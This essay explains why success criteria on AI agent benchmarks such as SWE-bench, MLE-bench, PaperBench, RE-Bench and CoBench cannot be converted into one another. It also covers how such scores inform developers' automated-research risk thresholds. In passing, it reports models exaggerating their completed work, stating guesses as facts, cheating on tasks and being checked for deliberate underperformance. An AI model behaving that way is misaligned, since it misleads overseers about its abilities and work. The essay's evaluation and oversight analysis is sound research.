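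| Place among 1,000 human teams, as on MLE-bench | Are the forecasts accurate enough for a medal? | 1 (80th, bronze) | 0 (400th, no medal) |
| Rubric, as on PaperBench | How much of the paper did the agent reproduce? | 55% | 80% |
| Distance to a 40-megawatt reference solution, as on RE-Bench | How far did the error fall towards the reference? | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The rubric gives half its weight to code, 30% to running the experiments and 20% to matching the paper's results. Agent A meets 80% of the code requirements, half of the execution requirements and none of the result requirements, so it scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. Agent B meets all of the code and execution requirements but none of the result requirements, so it scores 0.80.

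All eight grades are correct. A company that cares most about accuracy on ordinary days would prefer agent A, and one that must avoid crashes would prefer agent B. A sensible conversion between two scales would keep the agents in the same order. No conversion between the rubric and the distance can do that, because agent B is ahead on the rubric and behind on distance.

Agent A's grades could also change while its code stayed the same. If nobody had written a test for the 25-hour day, agent A would pass the tests. If 30 more teams had entered the competition and beaten 42 megawatts, it would come 110th out of 1,030 and win no medal. If the author of the reference solution had stopped at 60 megawatts, agent A would score 1.9 instead of 0.95.

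### Different zeros, units and ceilings

Benchmark scores have no shared fixed points from which to work out a conversion formula. Celsius can be converted into Fahrenheit because both scales measure temperature, and two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, are enough to give the formula.

| Benchmark | What a zero on one task can mean | Highest possible score on one task |
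|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Anything from no change at all to a patch that fails a single test | 1, for passing every test |
| MLE-bench | Anything from no file to a result one place below bronze | 1, for any medal |
| PaperBench | The judge found that the submission met no requirement | 100%, for meeting every requirement |
| RE-Bench | The result is no better than the starting solution | None on tasks that use a logarithm |

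An agent that scores 0 on RE-Bench may still have submitted a working program, and RE-Bench is the only benchmark here that allows scores below 0. An agent that doubles the reference solution's improvement scores 2 on RE-Bench, whereas MLE-bench's headline number gives no extra credit for improving from a bronze medal to a gold.

The benchmarks also use different units. One extra percentage point means five more tasks on SWE-bench Verified, but less than one more medal in a single pass through MLE-bench's 75 competitions. On PaperBench, it means one hundredth of the rubric weight, averaged over 20 papers. Rescaling every benchmark to run from 0 to 100 would not give the scores a common meaning.

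### What a percentage leaves out

A pass rate doesn't show how close the failures came to passing or how good the successes were. Suppose a benchmark grades 100 tasks from 0 to 1, counts 0.7 as a pass, and reports that an agent passed 40. If the passes all scored exactly 0.7 and the failures all scored 0, the average score was 0.28. If the passes all scored 1 and the failures all scored just under 0.7, the average was almost 0.82. The average can't be narrowed down any further without the individual scores.

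The reverse conversion also fails, because an agent with an average score of 0.5 could have passed anywhere from none to 71% of the tasks.

GSO and SWE-fficiency both ask agents to make programs faster, but they score the results differently. On GSO, an agent passes if its program is correct and reaches at least 95% of the speed of an expert's version, according to Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*. SWE-fficiency combines graded results with a harmonic average, which low values pull down sharply. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares eight submissions that appear on both leaderboards. The rank correlation between the official rankings was 0.452, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and 9 of the 28 pairs of submissions were in the opposite order.

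When the researchers applied a GSO-style pass mark to the SWE-fficiency results, the correlation with GSO's ranking rose to 0.762 and the number of reversed pairs fell to 6. But when they applied SWE-fficiency's rule to the GSO results they had, the correlation with the official SWE-fficiency ranking was only 0.238, with 11 reversed pairs. These figures are rough because they cover only eight submissions, and the researchers treat them as diagnostics rather than new rankings. The scoring rule affects the ranking, but applying the same rule to both benchmarks doesn't guarantee that their rankings agree. The researchers could run the comparison only because both benchmarks had released results for individual tasks.

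An overall percentage also doesn't show which tasks an agent solved. This is a problem even for METR's time horizon, because METR has to estimate both the horizon and how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* points out that one overall score can't determine both numbers. When METR had only an overall score for a benchmark, it assumed the steepness was the average from its own tasks.

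On those tasks, the shortcut usually gave a horizon within 25% of the full method's. It did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems where success falls much more steeply with length. There the shortcut estimated a much longer horizon from o4-mini's high overall scores than the individual results supported.

PaperBench's average combines different kinds of work, and the mix varies by paper. Code leaves make up 95% of one rubric's leaves and 6% of another's. In the main experiment by Starace and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 35.4% of the credit for code and 1.8% for execution, while o1 earned 19.5% and 5.7%. Claude had the higher replication score, 21.0% to o1's 13.2%, but o1 would have overtaken it if execution had carried a little over four times as much weight as code. A reader can't tell from the two totals alone which agent is better at getting experiments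 to run.

### People in one case, a solution in another

Beating RE-Bench's reference solution doesn't show where the agent would rank among human teams, unless somebody also enters the reference in a competition. An MLE-bench medal doesn't show how far the agent got towards the best solution an expert could write in a week.

Human performance also can't link the scales of two benchmarks, because it can vary greatly depending on who is measured. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on issues from METR's own code, the contractors they hired took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who already knew the code. The agents did about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times, but worse than one would expect from the maintainers'. A job that takes a maintainer one hour could therefore count as a one-hour task or as a task of 5 to 18 hours, depending on whose time the evaluator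 uses.

### Attempts are part of the criterion

An agent that fails a task today may succeed tomorrow, so a success criterion has to include the number of attempts and a rule for combining them. One common rule is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an evaluator runs an agent n times on a task and c of the runs succeed, the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

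Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 of 8 runs. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, 15 include neither success, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%, while pass@1 is 25%. Under a majority rule, which requires success in at least half of the runs, the agent fails the task. The same eight runs can therefore produce a score of 0%, 25% or 79%.

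Chan and colleagues calculated pass@k for each MLE-bench competition and averaged the results. With the same number of tries, o1-preview won medals almost twice as often as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o won a medal in 17.0% of competitions with six tries, and o1-preview in 16.9% with one, so a reader who saw only those two percentages would think the models equally good.

An agent's success rate over eight tries can't be calculated from its rate on one. If o1-preview had had a 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, eight independent tries at each would have produced at least one medal in 77% of competitions. The actual figure was 34.1%, because the model won medals repeatedly in some competitions and never in many others. Another agent with the same 16.9% rate might spread its medals more evenly and gain far more from extra tries.

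Extra tries should count only if the user can recognise the successful one, as on RE-Bench. A person with eight patches for a bug doesn't have SWE-bench's hidden tests to check them with, so they may pick a bad one.

PaperBench compares people's best of three attempts with agents' average score. Starace and colleagues also published the score of every run, so o1 can be scored by its best runs too. In its 12-hour runs with the second scaffold, o1 averaged 24.4% over the 20 papers. Taking its best run on each paper raises that to 29.8%. A similar gain on the three papers in the human comparison would close about a third of the gap between o1's 26.6% and the human 41.4%.

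### The closest available test

If scores on two benchmarks were closely enough correlated, perhaps we could still convert one into the other by fitting a line to past results. PaperBench and its code-only variant, Code-Dev, are the best candidates for this because they use the same papers and rubrics.

Even here, o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of just 0.48. Starace and colleagues fitted this line:

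PaperBench score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

A correlation of 0.48 means that the line accounts for only about 23% of the variation in the full scores. Some of the remaining variation is luck, because scores on a single paper vary so much between attempts. The line is therefore probably better at predicting an agent's average over 20 papers than its result on one. A fitted line always passes through the average of the data behind it. This is why the line converts o1's average of 43.4% on Code-Dev into 24.5%, almost exactly its real average on PaperBench, and why that match is not evidence that the line predicts well.

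The line is least reliable at high scores. It converts 93.0%, the Code-Dev score that Qwen reported for its Qwen3.8-Max model in 2026, into 47%, and a perfect 100% into 50%. But an agent with perfect code could score anywhere from about 50%, if it never ran the code, to 100%, if it ran all of it and matched every result.

The line can't distinguish these cases because o1 rarely got beyond writing code. With the second scaffold, it earned 4.5% of the credit for execution and none for matching results. A conversion fitted to o1 is reasonably accurate for agents that fail in the same way, but not for agents that can run their experiments.

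### Attempts to build a common scale

Some researchers have tried to connect many benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each AI model a single number for capability, and each benchmark one number for difficulty and another for slope:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

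As with METR's curve, the score is 50% where capability equals difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes with capability. In principle, one can therefore estimate a model's capability from its score on one benchmark and use it to calculate the model's expected score on another.

The method works better than the obstacles above might suggest. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores. The capability numbers also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. This is strong evidence that benchmark scores have a lot in common when they are used to track the general progress of AI models.

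The method is much weaker at converting a single score. SWE-bench Verified was one of the benchmarks where its predictions were off. It predicted too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Ho and colleagues take as weak evidence that Anthropic's models specialise more in code. When they tried to predict time horizons from SWE-bench Verified scores alone, the predictions were worse than guessing the average every time.

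The formula also can't represent scores above 100% or below 0, so RE-Bench's normalised scores don't fit it. Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. This means that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the results.

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) worked with individual tasks instead. They combined METR's tasks, which include RE-Bench, with SWE-bench Verified, part of MLE-bench and two other benchmarks, and estimated the difficulty of every task from which models passed it. On METR's tasks, this difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human completion time. They could then estimate how long people would need for tasks that nobody had timed.

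To do this, they had to turn every result into a pass or a fail. They split each Kaggle competition into three tasks: submitting a valid file, beating the median team and winning a medal. This keeps more information than the medal rate does, since a near miss and an invalid file no longer count the same. But the three tasks aren't independent, because no agent can win a medal without submitting a valid file. On the RE-Bench tasks, the conversion discards the size of an agent's improvement. The resulting shared scale of difficulty can help predict whether a model will pass a task, but not how good its solution will be.

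Ge and colleagues tested how well such predictions carry over to a new benchmark. They trained their method on three coding benchmarks and used it to predict which tasks agents would pass on a fourth. They measured how often the method gave a higher chance of success to an attempt that passed than to one that failed, so random guessing would score 50%. On SWE-Bench Pro, their best version scored 70%, compared with 57% for a prediction based only on each model's past success rate. When the training data also included results from SWE-Bench Pro, the score was 91%. Most of the information about performance on a new benchmark therefore still has to come from running agents on it.

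### What carries over between benchmarks

Strong models tend to do well on many tasks. Kwa and colleagues compared which of their 170 tasks each model completed and found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models, which means the models largely succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Some of this agreement was inevitable, because the tasks range in length from a few seconds to 30 hours, and nearly every model does better on the short ones. All the results were also scored as pass or fail, so the correlation doesn't show that different success criteria agree.

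If one model leads another by a wide margin on one software benchmark, it will usually lead on others too. This does not hold for close competitors, whose order may be unclear even on a single benchmark. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines 29 pairs of top entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and finds that the results do not establish which entry is better in any pair. Earlier audits of two other leaderboards found the same for 11 of 40 pairs on one and 4 of 9 on the other.

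In early results on MLE-bench, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were nearly tied, winning medals in 8.7% and 7.6% of their attempts. On PaperBench, the same version of GPT-4o scored 4.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%. PaperBench used a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and different scaffolds, so the benchmarks themselves may account for only part of the change. But a formula that converted GPT-4o's medal rate into its replication score would have underestimated Claude's replication score by a factor of more than five.

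### What a conversion would need

In the invented project, an evaluator who knows that agent A's error was 42 megawatts can convert it exactly, by looking up the agent's place on the leaderboard or calculating its distance to the reference solution. The bronze medal alone doesn't give enough information to do either. To find out how agent A would do on the tests or the rubric, the evaluator would need its program and would have to grade it again.

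When two benchmarks have different tasks, a score on one can at most help predict a score on the other. That prediction would require raw scores for each task and run, from the same agents on both benchmarks. Ge and colleagues list MLE-bench, PaperBench and RE-Bench among the benchmarks without public results for individual tasks, although Starace and colleagues published a score for every paper and run in their own PaperBench experiments.

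The same combination of model and scaffold also rarely appears on two leaderboards, as Ge and colleagues note. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, looked for earlier results on nine agent benchmarks from the models they planned to test. They found only two benchmarks on which anyone had run four or more of those models with the same scaffold. Scores depend heavily on the scaffold. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a scaffold built for the benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons. In web-browsing tasks, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another.

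Cost is one likely reason for the gaps. A run of SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, according to Ge and colleagues. Running o1 on all 20 PaperBench papers costs $8,000, plus about $1,300 for grading, according to Starace and colleagues. At those 2025 prices, running ten agents three times each on PaperBench alone would cost about $280,000.

The agents would have to range from weak to strong, and the researchers would have to check their formula on agents they hadn't used to fit it. They would also have to refit and recheck the formula as agents improved, or it could fail as the line from Code-Dev to PaperBench did.

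## How do these criteria enter judgements of autonomy risk?

A benchmark's success criterion determines an agent's score, but not which scores are cause for concern. A medal rate of 50% or 80% on MLE-bench can count as a warning only once someone explains what an agent at that level could do that a weaker one couldn't, and why that would be dangerous. Similarly, a normalised score of 1 on RE-Bench has no special meaning for safety, because it only shows that the agent matched one human-written solution.

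A risk threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for a closer look or stronger precautions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, gives two conditions for automated AI research, either of which is enough to meet the threshold. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that probably comes from automating research.

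Neither condition mentions a benchmark, so Anthropic has to draw a conclusion about its staff or its rate of progress from scores and other evidence. That inference can be a large one. For example, PRAXIST and Claude Code have nearly the same medal rates on MLE-bench, but Claude Code cost more than twelve times as much, which would matter in deciding whether an agent could affordably replace researchers.

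### Using a score to rule an ability out

Anthropic explicitly links a score to the first condition for one test, CoBench. The agent receives the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood on a past date, and must find the root cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. A language model grades the diagnosis against a rubric based on the cause the engineers found, so the criterion resembles PaperBench's.

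Anthropic adds a risk threshold of 85% to that criterion. It thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least that much, and possibly far more. Mythos 5.1 scored lower, which Anthropic counts as evidence that the model can't replace them.

If every adequate replacement for a researcher would score at least 85% on CoBench, a model that scores lower isn't an adequate replacement. But a model that scored 90% might still be a poor researcher, because finding the cause of a known fault is a small part of the job. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, which CoBench doesn't require.

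False fails are therefore the more dangerous grading error on CoBench. Suppose a model finds the right cause in 95% of cases, but the judge wrongly rejects 12% of its correct diagnoses. The model would score 0.95 × 0.88, or about 84%, and Anthropic would rule out an ability that it might have. Anthropic could make the same mistake if an agent gives up early. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below the earlier Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have run shorter investigations, but doubts that this changed its score much.

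### The benchmarks in recent assessments

RE-Bench is the only one of the four benchmarks named in the assessments below. OpenAI built MLE-bench and PaperBench with such assessments in mind. It has stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Anthropic still reports SWE-Bench Pro results under general capabilities, but doesn't cite them directly in its argument about autonomy risk.

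| Assessment | Measure | What counts as success | How results are combined | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google on Gemini 3 Pro | RE-Bench, five tasks | Progress towards a reference solution, with no pass mark | Best of 16 two-hour runs on four tasks, average on the fifth | The model improves research code about as much as the reference solutions do |
| METR on Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 tasks, five of them from RE-Bench | On RE-Bench, matching the average person after about eight hours | Pass rates over repeated runs, then a fitted curve | The model has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours |
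| METR on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | METR's time-horizon tasks | Passing each task, with three ways to treat cheating | Pass rates, then a fitted curve | No robust estimate: 11.3 hours to over 270 |
| Anthropic on Claude Mythos 5.1 | CoBench | Finding the cause the engineers found, with a risk threshold of 85% | Not given in the system card | The model can't yet replace research staff |
| Anthropic on Claude Mythos 5.1 | AECI, an index of many benchmarks | Each benchmark's own criterion | One number per model, compared with the past trend | Progress hasn't sped up further |

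The first two rows list results under the same benchmark name but use different measures of success. In February 2026 Google DeepMind reported an average RE-Bench score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 97% in METR's runs. These figures therefore don't show which model is the better research engineer.

The two averages cover partly different tasks. Google left out the chatbot and Rust tasks when it tested Gemini 3 Pro, while METR's five tasks include both. If Google kept the same set for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the averages share only three tasks. The standards differ too, because an agent can match METR's average person with a normalised score well below 1.

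How evaluators count repeated attempts may matter most. If an agent has a 25% chance of passing a task in each independent run, METR would report a success rate of about 25%. Under Google's rule, keeping the best of 16 runs would give a pass 99% of the time.

Comparisons within each set of results are more reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 clearly passed more of METR's RE-Bench tasks than Opus 4.5 did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro if Google's conventions stayed the same. To compare a Gemini model with a Claude model, a reader would need the raw scores from each run on the three shared tasks, with runs of equal length.

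Benchmarks can change even within one company. Anthropic warns that its September CoBench scores aren't directly comparable with those in its August 2026 risk report because it had added some problems, though it believes the additions made little difference.

### What replaces a test that every model passes

Recent Claude models have beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks. Anthropic did not conclude from these scores that its models could replace researchers. It no longer gives the tasks much weight, and it didn't run them on Mythos 5.1. The tasks were useful while models failed them, because failure was good evidence that a model lacked an ability, but success turned out to give little evidence about whether a model could do the rest of a researcher's job.

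METR has had a similar problem with its time horizons. In May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR's update that month added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Harder tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but they still need answers that a grader can check.

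Anthropic's most important evidence is now its own staff's experience. The model would succeed by this standard if researchers could hand their work over to it, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 isn't close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how much it had finished and ignored important instructions. It also kept repeating actions that weren't working.

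An automatic grader could miss most of these faults. A program can pass its tests even if the agent's summary of the work is misleading, and a manager who relied on that summary could make a bad decision. Outsiders can't check this evidence, because Anthropic describes the failures in general terms, without quoting examples or giving a rate.

Surveys quantify such impressions, though not always reliably. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. In its review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

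People also tend to misjudge how much AI helps them. A May 2026 report on a survey of AI use (METR, 2026) mentions an earlier study in which people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who knew about such findings, gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group in the survey. A survey can therefore show what researchers believe about a model, but not how much it actually speeds up their work.

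Another approach is to set tasks without an answer key and have experts judge the work. In one METR task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and a design succeeded if METR's researchers found it useful. None did, according to Newsroom America. In another, models had to rate philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR saw the same split when it tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic. The model did much better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. But it remained below expert level on Sunlight, where the agent does open-ended research and writes a report. METR thinks Anthropic may have trained its models on tasks similar to the speedrun, which would make the strong result weaker evidence of general research ability.

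METR (2026) judged the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on the speedrun and on information from Anthropic. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. A reader who saw only the speedrun results might have reached a more alarming conclusion.

Expert judgement also has drawbacks. METR's researchers may disagree about which evaluation designs are useful, and grading takes time they could spend on other work. A model could also fail because the evaluation it designed didn't suit METR's interests. But a task like this tests whether an agent can do something that experts want, which is closer to the worry about automated research than testing whether it can speed up a training script.

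Evaluators can also ask a developer whether the test results are misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a checklist that OpenAI answered before the release of GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident in its measurements. The checklist has no score, and it succeeds if it gives evaluators good reason to believe the scores they already have. A language model also searched GPT-5's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of cheating.

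### Measuring how much AI speeds up research

A model could speed up research a great deal before it could replace researchers, and METR criticised Anthropic's February report for neglecting this possibility. Evaluators can measure this speed-up with an experiment or by tracking a company's overall progress.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, a task much like one in RE-Bench. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

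Success here means needing less human time to reach the same result. This avoids one of RE-Bench's difficulties, the choice of scoring scale, because two people who reach the same running time score equally whether the evaluator uses seconds or logarithms of seconds. The human time saved also has a practical meaning that a normalised score lacks.

But speeding up one task speeds up research as a whole by less. If such tasks took up 30% of a researcher's time and everything else stayed the same, a 1.8-times speed-up on them would mean the whole job took 0.7 + 0.3/1.8, or about 87%, of the original time. The overall speed-up would be about 1.15 times. The experiment also compares one AI model with another, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working alone.

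Anthropic tracks overall progress with the AECI, its version of an index from Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmark results into one number for each model, much as Ho and colleagues did. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, Opus 5 scored 160.73 and Mythos 5 scored 159.46, with confidence intervals 9 to 11 points wide. Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds models, so old and new values don't match exactly.

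In September, Anthropic concluded from the AECI that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump, after which progress continued at its old rate. But two months later, METR estimated that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Both readings can be reasonable, depending on the period chosen. Suppose an index normally rises by 12 points a year, and one model adds a jump of 10 points. Over the year that includes the jump, the index rises by 22 points, or 1.8 times the usual amount. The following year, it rises by 12 again. An analyst needs enough models from after the jump to tell whether growth has become faster.

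METR had data from models that Anthropic hadn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump, but that the unreleased ones contradict it. That is a good reason to prefer METR's reading, though the size of the acceleration remains uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers; an index built from benchmark scores has the same limits as the benchmarks.

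### A threshold at two

Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. This turns a graded estimate into a yes or a no, and Anthropic's August figures were very close to the threshold. Publicly, it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

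The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. A public answer of "not yet" leaves this out, just as a pass rate leaves out near misses. The omission matters more in the public answer because readers may take "not yet" as reassurance.

The result also depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR's rough guess is about 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times the old rate, which is below the threshold. But the policy's wording is "dramatic acceleration" for reasons that probably relate to automation, and a doubling that comes mostly from AI could meet that description. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it does.

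Crossing Anthropic's early-warning threshold wouldn't by itself mean that a catastrophe was likely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These conclusions are consistent because an early warning is only useful if it comes before the danger.

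### Fixed cut-offs or overall judgement?

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy put less emphasis on thresholds that rule a capability in or out and more on assessing the risk as a whole, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

There is a good case for this change. Anthropic's models passed its automated research tasks long before they could do a researcher's job, so a rule that treated those passes as decisive would have raised a false alarm. A fixed cut-off can also miss a capable model if the grader rejects good work or the agent stops early. Someone who weighs all the evidence can notice that a model cheated or was trained on similar tasks, and can consider skills that no benchmark measures.

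The main argument for fixed cut-offs is that developers judge their own models and have a commercial interest in releasing them. A developer that hasn't named a worrying score in advance can always decide that the latest one isn't high enough. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but thinks most of the company's decisions are good. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on biology but asks what higher number would have changed it. On automated research, Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate and thinks Anthropic was wrong to decide that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold.

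Outsiders can also check a cut-off more easily than a judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's reading of data they can't examine.

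A cut-off is easiest to defend when acting on it too early causes little disruption. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic already applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution, so nobody needed to settle whether 0.81 was meaningfully above 0.80. A false alarm about automated research could be much more disruptive if it delayed a release, which gives a developer more reason to dispute a narrow result.

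Developers can combine the two approaches, as Anthropic did with CoBench. It chose a score and explained why a model below that score probably couldn't replace the company's staff, but left the meaning of a higher score to judgement. Anthropic could do the same for its other evidence by stating before each assessment which survey answers, expert verdicts or speed-up estimates would change its conclusion.
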